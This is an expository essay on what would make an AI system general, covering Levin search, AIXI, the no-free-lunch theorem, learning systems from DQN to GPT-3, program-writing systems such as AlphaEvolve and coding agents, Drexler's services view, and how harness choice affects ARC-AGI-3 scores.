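The difficulty is the factor 2^(l(p)). If the shortest useful solver is 100 bits long and takes one second, the search could take 2^100 seconds, or about 4 × 10^22 years, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and even a very terse FizzBuzz in Python needs around sixty.

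Levin search, published in 1973, does well on nearly all of the four conditions. It is one short program. Its user supplies only a way to check answers, which is a statement of the problem and contains no advice on solving it. It covers every problem whose answers can be checked quickly. That excludes the landlord's letter, because no quick procedure can verify a translation. Levin search would eventually solve many of the problems AI researchers work on, but a working general AI must finish in a reasonable time, and Levin search would do so only on problems with extremely short solutions.

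Hutter's algorithm reduces the huge factor to five. It spends a tenth of its time listing mathematical proofs, looking for those that show a program solves the problem correctly and has a known limit on its running time. It spends another tenth calculating those limits for the problem at hand, and the rest running whichever program currently has the lowest limit. If a much faster, still undiscovered way of multiplying large tables of numbers exists and has such a proof, the algorithm will eventually use it. But the time needed to find the proof grows as 2 to the power of its length, and proofs are usually long. This astronomical number is now added to the running time instead of multiplying it, but Hutter admits that it is still "tremendous".

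Using experience is a better way to shorten the search. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, develop Solomonoff's suggestion that a solver can use past problems to describe new solutions more briefly, for example by reusing parts of old ones. They prove that the greatest possible speed-up doubles with every bit of information that the past data and the solution share. If the past data supplied 70 of the 100 bits in the example, the search would take up to 34 years. With 80 bits it would take up to twelve days, and with 90 about seventeen minutes. Researchers have built a search of this kind that saves successful code from earlier tasks, and it found a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs.

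Achille and Soatto also argue that a language model reasoning step by step can serve as a universal solver if something checks its answers. Blind enumeration is universal too, so this is no special achievement. They themselves warn that a model with unlimited computing power could become a "savant" that solves everything by brute force without understanding anything. They propose measuring success per unit of time, which is a stricter form of the requirement that the program finish.

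### AIXI and its approximation

Levin search needs a problem that stands still while the search goes on. Hutter's best-known theoretical design, AIXI, is for an agent, meaning a program that acts, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward, and acts again. It does not know the rules of its surroundings. At each step, AIXI considers every program q that could have produced everything it has observed so far, and gives it a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. It then finds the plan π with the largest value of

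*Σ 2^(−l(q)) × R(q, π),*

where the sum runs over all those programs, and R(q, π) is the total reward that π would earn, up to some fixed number of steps ahead, if q were the true description of the world. It performs the first action of that plan and starts again.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Shane Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), illustrate it with an intelligence-test question that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but a formula with fourth powers also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58. Both rules fit, but the program for adding two each time is much shorter.

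Legg and Hutter used the same weighting to define intelligence itself, as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The score of an agent π is

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).*

Here μ is an environment, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Deep Blue would have a high V for chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue would do badly in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score lower than a very simple learner that keeps a table of the rewards its actions have brought and usually repeats the best action. Their measure therefore rewards breadth without requiring human-level skill at anything.

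The weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. I think the weights also suit ordinary tasks badly, because an environment that takes a thousand more bits to describe than another gets 1/2^1,000 of its weight. The work of a clinic or a repair shop would therefore hardly affect the score, while toy environments could affect it greatly.

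AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, but it is impossible to run. To find the programs that agree with its experience, it would have to determine which programs will eventually produce the right output and which will run forever without doing so, and no program can determine this in every case. Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a function is "limit computable" if it has an "anytime algorithm", whose successive guesses eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody may be able to tell when. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI is not limit computable. A version that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward is limit computable, but there is still no limit on how long it might take.

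The score has a similar problem, because no program can compute K. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the score into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Any such test must use a finite sample of environments, so it can only estimate the score.

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built a runnable agent based on AIXI. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors, which guess each next bit from a limited number of recent bits, and kept the preference for simple predictors. The agent samples hundreds of possible futures instead of working through all of them, and looks further into the promising ones.

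The agent was tested on nine small problems, including mazes, tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random, three-card poker, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, and a version of Pac-Man with a very restricted view. It was not given the rules of any of them. It sent and received bits, and some of the bits it received were the reward.

In the Tiger problem, for instance, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and finding the gold earns 10. Listening loses 1 point and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door where the tiger was not heard still loses 6.5 points on average. After two reports that agree, the chance of being right is about 97%, and opening that door gains nearly 7 points on average. The agent had to discover all of this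 from its rewards.

With enough practice, the agent played close to the best possible on every problem except Pac-Man, for which nobody knows the best play. It needed 2,500 rounds of experience for a maze with a piece of cheese and five million for three-card poker. Choosing an action took between a tenth of a second and about thirteen seconds on a workstation. In Pac-Man, which has about 10^60 possible states, the agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

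This is evidence that one learning program can handle several games. It is weaker evidence of a general AI than the agent's derivation from AIXI would suggest. The agent learned a separate model for each problem, and for each one the researchers chose how many recent bits it used, how many steps it planned ahead, and how often it experimented. Veness and colleagues also thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. AIXI's guarantee covers every computable environment, but they had to give up most of that range to make the agent run. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), which calls their agent the first practical approximation of AIXI, extends the approach so that people can add background knowledge more easily. This may well improve the results, but if people have to write new knowledge for each domain, they are still preparing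 problems for the program, as they did for GPS.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

If the no-free-lunch theorem ruled out a general learner, there would be little point in looking for a better approximation of AIXI. Goldfeder and colleagues used the theorem to argue against the idea of general intelligence, as described earlier, but their one-sentence summary omits the assumption that the theorem mainly depends on.

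David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learning method, including random guessing, gets the same average score across all possible rules that assign answers to a finite set of inputs. The average gives each rule equal weight, and the score counts only inputs that were not in the training data. A year later, Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result for search. Averaged over all possible functions with equal weight, every method that never tests the same point twice does equally well after the same number of tests.

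The example of ten yes-or-no inputs from the discussion of LeCun and Hassabis shows why. If a learner has seen the correct answers for 1,000 of the 1,024 combinations, 2^24 rules (nearly 17 million) fit all those answers. For each of the other 24 combinations, half of these rules give "yes" and half give "no", so any prediction the learner makes is right under exactly half of them.

This result depends on treating all the rules as equally likely, including the vast majority that have no pattern and no use. Real problems have patterns. Neighboring points in a photograph usually have similar colors, a word tends to mean today what it meant yesterday, and amplifiers obey the same physics in every workshop. A learner that assumes such regularities will do better than one that doesn't on problems that have them, and worse on problems that systematically violate them. The theorem allows a learner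 to do well on everything people want solved, as long as it does badly on the useless rules.

A universal solver like Levin's does not break any no-free-lunch theorem, though Achille and Soatto remark that it sounds as though it must. Its running time includes the factor 2^(l(p)), where l(p) is the length of a program p that gives the right answers. For a rule with no pattern, the shortest such program is about as long as the list of answers, so the factor makes the solver too slow to be useful.

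Legg and Hutter could not have used equal weights, because equal weights cannot be spread over infinitely many environments. Someone who dislikes their preference for simplicity can choose other weights. The theorem does rule out a learner that beats guessing without any assumption about the problems it will meet. So a claim of generality should come with some description of the range of problems it covers, and that range cannot reasonably be all problems.

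### From DQN to GPT-3

Since 2015, researchers have built learning systems that handle many more tasks and far richer inputs than the AIXI approximation did. These systems differ greatly in how many trained models they needed.

DQN, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015, learned to play 49 Atari 2600 games. It used a neural network that took the screen image as input and estimated how many points each joystick action would lead to. The design, learning algorithm and settings were the same for every game, although the team had chosen the settings by testing them on a handful of the games. On more than half of the 49, DQN reached at least three-quarters of a professional human tester's score. It scored almost nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to do many things right before earning any points. The team trained a network from scratch for each game, using about 38 days'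 worth of play. This produced 49 separate programs, and the one trained on *Breakout* could not play *Pong*.

AlphaZero (2017), also from DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without studying human games, and beat the strongest existing programs in all three. People gave it the rules and a way to encode each game's board and moves. Training took nine hours for chess and thirteen days for Go, on thousands of specialized processors. The same method worked for all three games, but it trained a separate network for each.

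Danijar Hafner and colleagues first described DreamerV3 in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in 2025. It learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions, then practises inside that model. With the same settings throughout, it learned more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control, and *Minecraft*, where it found diamonds without human demonstrations. The fixed settings matter because tuning for each task is a common kind of hidden human work. DreamerV3 still trained a separate network for each task.

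For Gato (2022), DeepMind deliberately trained a single network, with about 1.2 billion weights, on 604 tasks, some of them very different from each other. Gato is one program in the full sense because it used the same weights to play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of the tasks, it scored at least half as well as an expert, usually another program.

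Gato learned mostly by imitation. For the simulated tasks, DeepMind recorded specialist programs that were good at each task and trained Gato to do what they did. When DeepMind held back four tasks to test Gato on something new, it needed further training on demonstrations of each, and its earlier training gave it no advantage in the Atari game *Boxing*. So Gato met the condition of being one program, but its developers had trained it on solutions that people or other programs had already found for most of its problems.

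OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) is older than Gato but needed less preparation for each task. It was a language model with 175 billion weights, trained on a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. Users described a task in ordinary words, usually with a few worked examples, and GPT-3 attempted a new case without any change to its weights. It could translate, answer trivia questions, unscramble words, and use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition.

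Arithmetic was a useful test of whether GPT-3 had merely memorized answers. Given some examples in the prompt, it got about 80% of three-digit additions right. OpenAI looked for 2,000 of these sums in the training text and found 17. But GPT-3 got less than 10% of five-digit additions right. It also did no better than guessing when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

| System | Tasks | Trained models | Prepared for each task |
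|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI approximation (2009) | 9 | 9 | Settings, an encoding, and practice |
| DQN (2015) | 49 | 49 | Practice |
| AlphaZero (2017) | 3 | 3 | Rules, an encoding, and practice |
| DreamerV3 (2025) | Over 150 | One per task | Practice |
| Gato (2022) | 604 | 1 | Recorded demonstrations or other training data |
| GPT-3 (2020) | No fixed number | 1 | A description and usually some examples |

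The examples in GPT-3's prompt are also problem-specific work, since three solved additions don't help with a translation. But they take only a few minutes to write and don't contain the answer to the new case. Judged by how much problem-specific work each system needs, GPT-3 has a better claim to be a general AI than AlphaZero, although AlphaZero was superhuman at its games and GPT-3 was often worse than a schoolchild at its tasks. GPT-3 also had something like the store of common-sense knowledge that McCarthy wanted, but it learned this from text, so nobody had to write axioms such as the one that a bird with its feet in concrete can't fly.

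### Could the learning algorithm be the general AI?

This way of counting is arguably unfair to DQN and DreamerV3. DQN's training program, not a programmer, produced the network that plays *Breakout*, and it produced the other 48 players too, using only the screen, the score and the available actions. If we draw the system boundary around the training program, as OpenCog's defender suggested for a general AI that writes narrow ones, then one running program learned 49 games, and its 49 networks are more like stored results than separate programs.

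I think this argument largely succeeds for a particular training program with fixed settings, such as DreamerV3. A person who starts DreamerV3 on a new task may only need to connect the task and wait. Storing its results in separate networks does not by itself make it a mere method. Like the seed program that teaches itself chess, it would meet the definition if it learned the clinic's timetable, the landlord's letter and the faulty amplifier without help.

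But connecting the task is easy only if someone has already built a place to practise. DQN could lose thousands of games of *Breakout* with almost no consequences because Atari had written the game, including its score, decades earlier. For the amplifier, somebody who knows a lot about faulty amplifiers would have to write a simulator that produces realistic faults and rewards a correct diagnosis. For the letter, somebody who knows German would have to supply the score. This problem-specific work is easy to overlook in a benchmark made of existing games, because it was done before the benchmark was assembled. DreamerV3's results on 150 tasks are good evidence of a learner that is general over games and simulated control, a much narrower range than the word "general" alone suggests.

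Another weakness is that these training programs start each task from nothing. After 48 games, DQN needed as much practice for the 49th as it had for the first. A person who had learned 48 video games would expect to learn the next one more easily. According to Achille and Soatto's result, knowledge carried over from past problems is what makes a universal search practical.

The argument about a particular training program also doesn't extend to a learning algorithm in the abstract. Nearly all the neural networks described here learned by some form of gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network's weights. If gradient descent were itself a general AI, anyone who used it to train a spam filter would already have a general AI, and we couldn't say how GPT-3 differs from a network that can only play *Pong*. Both learned by gradient descent, so the difference must come from what people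 trained them on and from the resulting programs.

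## Programs that write programs

Some programs build solvers by writing ordinary code, rather than by adjusting numbers as a training algorithm does. With these programs, a general method is hardest to distinguish from a working general AI. A program that could write any software on request would be a method of writing software, but it would also be very close to a general AI, because anyone with a new problem could ask it for a solver and run the result.

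### Automatic programming

Programmers have hoped for such a program since the 1940s, under the name "automatic programming". In 1985, after resigning from a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American shield against nuclear missiles, the software engineer David Parnas wrote several short essays on why nobody could make the shield's software trustworthy. One of them explained why he expected little from having computers write it.

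Parnas replied that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for using a higher-level language than programmers already had. The oldest paper he knew on the subject, by Saul Gorn, described what we now call an assembler. Programmers at the time punched holes in paper tape by hand. With Gorn's system, they would write a short code such as CLA, and the computer would punch the holes. Later, people used the same phrase for compilers that translated FORTRAN and ALGOL.

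These tools saved a great deal of work, but the clinic described earlier would still have needed a programmer. If its manager typed a request for a timetable of the sixty appointments, with no double bookings and as little waiting as possible, a compiler would stop at the first line with an error message. A programmer would first have to work out a scheduling procedure and write it in the compiler's language. Parnas observed that when a specification describes an algorithm, writing the specification is really writing a program.

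Parnas also considered specifications that describe only the result, as the manager's request does. A computer could follow the request literally by trying every order of the sixty appointments and keeping the best, but there are about 8 × 10^81 orders. He thought that programs produced from such specifications would usually be "woefully inefficient", and he doubted they would be practical where computing power was limited and deadlines were strict. Today's language models avoid this problem by writing a sensible procedure instead of one that tries every order.

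Another of his observations has held up better. People make mistakes in specifications just as they do in programs, and they often can't decide what they need until they have a working system to try. The clinic's manager, for example, may not think to mention lunch breaks until the first timetable leaves them out.

### Searching with hand-made parts

A program can find code that nobody has written if it has some building blocks and a test for success. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that Chollet published in 2019, became a popular test for programs of this kind. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes each task as a few pairs of colored grids, usually about three, and a new grid without a partner. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to the new grid. Every task follows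 a different rule, so it should be impossible to prepare for a particular one.

In 2020 Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, ran a three-month competition with 100 hidden ARC tasks. The winning program solved 20 of them. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) explains that the top two programs both started with a fixed set of grid operations that people had defined, and searched for a chain of them that turned every example input into the matching output. If the rule was to keep only the largest shape and flip it, the chain might be "find the largest shape, crop to it, flip it".

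According to *Formal Fields* (2020), the winner built chains of four instructions in a language of his own. He spent his time speeding up the search and guessing which ideas the hidden tasks might use, so he could add those ideas to the language.

By making "find the largest shape" a single instruction, the programmer had already done most of the search. With a hundred operations, there are a hundred million possible chains of four, which a fast program can search. Specifying one chain takes only about 27 bits. In an ordinary programming language, the code to find the largest shape could alone take hundreds of bits, and each extra bit doubles the time that Levin search needs.

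None of these operations would help to schedule appointments or translate a letter. The winner wrote that he didn't feel his solution "brings us closer to AGI". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* also expresses doubt that a similar search would approach human performance on ARC, even with many more operations. Hand-made operations could still solve many of the original tasks, since *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that basic program search could have scored 49% as early as 2020. But a higher score of this kind would mainly have been evidence that people had thought of more useful operations.

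### AlphaEvolve and its scoring function

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to change programs instead of hand-made operations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an imitation of natural selection. The system keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the best go back into the population. Because the model was trained on a large amount of code, it can propose a known scheduling technique or an unusual variation on one without anyone having to list the possibilities first.

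The user still has to prepare each problem. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption code for Google's AI chips, says that a human programmer supplies task-specific instructions, an initial piece of code and the evaluator. For the clinic, the initial code might book patients in the order they phoned. The evaluator might count double bookings and add up the minutes patients spend waiting.

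The evaluator is specific to the clinic but, like the answer check in Levin search, it only defines the problem. AlphaEvolve is also much more general than the winner of the 2020 competition. The same software works on mathematical constructions and encryption code, and its users don't need to know the solution in advance.

An evaluator can also contain advice. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends giving partial credit to programs that pass only some tests, because this helps the search find improvements sooner. Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables* shows users how to mark the code that AlphaEvolve may change, and recommends putting as many firm constraints as possible in the code it may not change. These choices can narrow the search considerably.

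*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and the scoring rules that best guided it toward valid solutions. Some of this was the work Parnas described, finding out what one wants by seeing what one gets. A human contractor would also need to know what the client wants. But when experts adjust the score to lead the search to good answers, they are helping to solve the problem, and AlphaEvolve should not get all the credit for the result.

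The evaluator also limits the range of problems. Google Cloud tells users to calculate the score in their own code, not with the language model. This is easy enough for a timetable, but it excludes the landlord's letter, as Levin search does.

### Refinement loops

Chollet and colleagues use the term "refinement loop" for repeatedly using feedback to turn a program into a slightly better one. They call this the central theme of AI progress in 2025. The "program" can be code, which can be run to get feedback, but it can also be a network's weights or a chain of written reasoning.

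In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Jeremy Berman describes how he used language models to compete on ARC. His first system had a model write hundreds of Python functions for a task, ranked them by how well they handled the example grids, and developed new ones from the best. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the benchmark, the rules were often too intricate to express neatly in Python, so he had the models write instructions in English instead. English instructions need a language model to carry them out, so the model both wrote the programs and ran them.

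Loops like Berman's no longer depend on hand-made grid operations. Another system, SOAR, improves its language model by training it on its own attempts. ARC Prize (2025), the organization that now runs the ARC contests, reports that SOAR reached up to 52% on the original version of ARC without a specialized language written by people. The tasks were different, so this score isn't directly comparable with the 20% from 2020, but it shows that a program can now do work for which the earlier winner relied on his own guesses.

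Refinement can be expensive. Chollet and colleagues tested a loop from the company Poetiq that sends a commercial model's answers back to the model for improvement. The loop raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

Unlike most problems, an ARC task comes with its own test, because any proposed rule has to reproduce the example pairs. Chollet and colleagues judged that AI could reliably automate a kind of task if the model had enough knowledge of the subject and the task provided verifiable feedback. They also warned that building verifiers is expensive, specialized work, and that each loop they had seen was made for one domain. If people have to build a new verifier for every domain, they are still doing problem-specific work, even if a program writes all the solutions.

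### Agents that write their own tools and checks

A coding agent can also take over some of this work. The clinic's manager could give it the original request and a list of appointments. The agent could write a scheduler and a second program that checks for double bookings, run both, and correct the scheduler until the second program finds none. After that, the manager would only have to review the result.

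| System | Who supplies the specification | Who supplies the building blocks | Who supplies the test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The programmer, as a complete procedure | The programmer, with help from existing code libraries | The programmer |
| Winner of the 2020 ARC contest | The benchmark's designers, as example grids | The contestant, as hand-made grid operations | The benchmark's designers, through the same examples |
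| AlphaEvolve | The user, in words and code | The language model, starting from the user's program | The user, as a scoring program |
| Coding agent | The user, in ordinary language | The model, with existing code libraries | The agent during the work, and the user at the end |

A check that the agent writes is weaker evidence than an independent one. Suppose the agent has assumed that any of the doctors can do ultrasound scans, when only one can. If the scheduler and the checking program both contain this mistake, every test will pass and the timetable will still be wrong, so someone at the clinic has to notice the error. Doing so does not make that person the author of the timetable, though telling the agent how to rearrange it might.

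In 2026 agents did this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, in which players have to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize (2026) awarded first place in an early round of its contest to "The Duck", an agent from Tufa Labs that runs on a fairly small open model with 27 billion weights. The agent's harness presents the state of the game as Python variables. The model writes code to examine them, runs the code, makes a move and checks what changed.

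Tufa Labs deliberately kept the harness generic. The team found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance, and that it did better when it could improvise. In 2020, by contrast, hand-made operations had been the most important part of the winning program. The agent that came second in 2026 still had some hand-made help, including a rule, based on a person's guess about how the games work, that its fallback clicks should favor small, button-like shapes in rare colors. The second- and third-placed agents picked moves without writing code, so writing code was not the only way to do well.

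GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model from OpenAI, wrote more elaborate tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra playing in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code in a sandbox, an area closed off from the rest of the computer. For each game, Astra wrote programs to read the board, model the rules, search for moves and plan ahead. In longer runs, these programs grew into small software libraries, each for a single game.

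One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, maze_solver.py, then added the rules of combat in combat_solver.py and a model of the patrols' movements in patrol_solver.py. It also wrote sync_state.py, which tested Astra's understanding of the rules by comparing its predictions with what happened in the game. A wrong prediction would show that the model of the game needed correcting, even before the player lost.

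These programs are narrow. A model of patrols in tu93 is no use in most other games or in the clinic. The evidence of generality is that Astra could write a different set for each game. Astra also scored 99.9% in another harness, without the PRO-LONG sandbox, so it didn't need these programs to do well. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

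By late 2026, coding agents could supply building blocks and checks that people had to write for the winning program in the 2020 contest. The games are still an easier setting than most workplaces, because their rules don't change at random and they respond to every move immediately. An agent that makes a clinic's schedule may have to wait days to learn that its model of the doctors was wrong.

### Where to draw the boundary

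The defender of OpenCog argued that a system that writes a narrow solver for each problem is general if we count the system and its solvers together. The notation from the discussion of LISP can make this precise. Let d be a description of a problem, x the data, and G a program that writes programs. G turns the description into a solver, G(d), and the universal computer U runs that solver on the data. We can call the whole arrangement W:

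*W(d, x) = U(G(d), x).*

W is one program, even though it runs a different solver for each problem. Unlike LISP, it doesn't need anyone to supply the solver, because G writes it. If G is entirely software and writes a working solver for every problem in a broad range, then W solves every problem in that range.

It helps to define what counts as part of the system before a problem arrives, and then record everything people supply from outside it. People give a compiler a complete solution. They give AlphaEvolve the problem and its evaluator, and may also supply months of adjustments that guide the search. When Astra plays tu93, the harness supplies the game and a place to run code, while Astra produces maze_solver.py and the other tools itself. If a programmer reads an agent's tenth attempt, spots the bug and explains how to fix it, the programmer has supplied part of the solution. So has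 a person who picks the one good answer out of ten, if the agent could not have identified it.

What people put inside the boundary beforehand also matters. The 2020 ARC winner worked through the hidden tasks without help, but its operations were all designed for colored grids, so it could write programs for unfamiliar grid puzzles and nothing else. An all-purpose code library is different, because people would have written it whether or not the clinic existed. But if an agent could make timetables only by downloading a finished clinic scheduler, its success would be evidence that it can find software, and it might fail on a problem that nobody had already solved.

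Not every problem calls for a new program. A coding agent can translate a letter from German directly, because the language model inside it can already translate German. Writing a translation program from scratch would be unnecessary work. Any claim that an agent is general because it can program therefore has to account for what the model can do without programming.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) looked for generality in a different place from much of the earlier writing on advanced AI, which had imagined a single agent that learns, plans and acts. He began with the separate services that AI companies were already selling, such as translation and image recognition. A translation service may need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it only translates, and it doesn't need to contain the system that developed it.

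Drexler argued that developing a new service is also a task that other services could do. One might interpret a client's request, while others suggest designs, build and test the software, monitor it in use and improve it. Such a collection could take on an unfamiliar task by first producing a service for it. On this view, general intelligence is an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, which Drexler calls "not itself a thing or an agent, but a pool of functionality". He named the idea Comprehensive AI Services, and in a talk at the 2018 EA Global conference he explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in AGI.

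This is the boundary argument on a much larger scale. The four conditions require a single program, but that program can contain more than one agent. The whole collection can therefore satisfy them, as long as software interprets the clinic's request, chooses the right services and builds the timetable.

People could still be doing a large share of the work, however. Drexler expected that defining new areas for automated search would depend on human insight for some time. The AI companies of 2019 could already have produced services for many tasks, but their engineers would have had to develop each one. A pool that includes those engineers is general in the way that the building trade is, which can put up almost any building, but that is little evidence of what its tools could do without builders.

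Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that complex tasks divide neatly into services. While writing about Drexler's report, he had to keep his overall impression in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He also argued that people use mostly the same mental abilities for different tasks, so if many services need those abilities, building them once in a single system should be more efficient.

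Ngo's most important objection for the question of generality is that even if every service is narrow, combining them to do something new requires a broad understanding of the world. The service that combines them would need that understanding, so it would be general. Drexler could answer that a group of narrower services might do the coordinating, as departments do in a company. Ngo anticipated this reply, and thought the main disagreement was over whether such an arrangement could compete with a unified system.

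Language models have so far been evidence for Ngo's side of this argument. The same model can interpret the clinic's request, write its scheduler and translate the landlord's letter. Companies train such models once, at great expense, and adapt them to particular jobs fairly cheaply. Drexler has acknowledged that he had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, and that language models showed how one technology could provide many. But he has kept his main idea. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his more recent summary, describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity", and notes that developers increasingly combine several models and tools in one system.

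Coding agents partly fit both accounts. A single model does most of the understanding and coordination, as Ngo expected, but the programs it writes can be as narrow and separate as Drexler's services. Once the clinic has its scheduler, the staff can run it every morning without the model. If a new doctor works only on alternate Thursdays and the scheduler can't represent that, they will need the agent or a programmer again.

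## Where the system ends: model, harness and human help

A language model needs a harness, the software around it, to play a game or book an appointment, so anyone who credits a program with a result has to decide how much of the harness counts as part of the program. The best documented case is ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games for which GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools. ARC Prize has run the same models on the same games with different harnesses, and the harness sometimes mattered as much as the model.

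### Unfamiliar games and how ARC Prize scores them

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 turn-based games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press one of up to five keys, undo the last action, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The screen shows no words or numbers, and each game has a meaningless code name, such as tr87, to avoid revealing the goal. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

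ARC Prize has published 25 of the games and keeps the other 110 private. It uses 55 of these, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. The remaining 55 are for its contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and were designed to work differently.

To measure human performance, ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco to try each game once, without practice. About ten people attempted each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. So when ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried bp35 did.

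The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

*level score = min(1.15, human actions / AI actions)²*

"Human actions" is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. If that number is 10 and the AI takes 100 actions, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%. In practice, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human number, when finishing the level would earn only 4%. An unfinished level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking time and running code don't lower the score.

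Within a game, each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much. In a six-level game, a player who finishes only the first three levels, using as many actions as people do, gets 6/21, or about 29%, while one who finishes all six but uses twice as many actions gets 25%. So a low score can come from taking extra actions as well as from failing to understand the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

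### The rule against preparation

ARC Prize wants its official scores to measure developer-aware generalization, which is how well a system handles problems that are new to both the system and its developers. It therefore tries to exclude two kinds of preparation. One is task-specific preparation, in which someone who knows the public games trains or configures a system for them. The other is domain-specific preparation, in which someone trains a system on many imitation games, or writes strategies into its harness that are useful only for games of this type.

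For the official scores, every model gets the same short prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The models get no tools or advice. ARC Prize never reports official scores on the public games. To show why, it released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying moves that people made.

ARC Prize also tested a less extreme case. It hired researchers to build general harnesses with access to only three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tried the harnesses on the rest. A team at Duke University built one that let the model write Python code to search the record of its moves. On a variant of tr87, this harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. On bp35, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness.

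The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that performance with an engineered harness on games its designers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't. These two results don't quite support that, because neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers knew. The harness worked on tr87, which half of the people who tried it finished, and failed on bp35, which was among the hardest games for people and which only one in seven finished. The test does show that Opus 4.6 could perceive the grid and play well in this format with the right software around it, so its score of zero on tr87 without the harness was not due to the model alone. The replay harness is much better evidence for the rule itself, since it gets a perfect score without any intelligence.

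### Scores with two harnesses

At the launch in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. The scores below are all for the semi-private games. ARC Prize now calls its minimal setup the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Since September, ARC Prize has also used a Provider Adapter, which relies on memory features that the model's developer designed. The adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

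| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

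The figure for Opus 5 is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the Standard scores for the last three models are from Paktechstan's news report on the results ARC Prize released in December. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score per model and does not name the harness. For the OpenAI and Google models, that score matches the adapter score, so Fable 5.2's 97.7% almost certainly comes from the adapter too.

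Even with the minimal harness, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months, so most of the progress doesn't depend on whether adapter results are accepted. But the choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by eleven points with the Standard harness but trails it slightly with the adapter.

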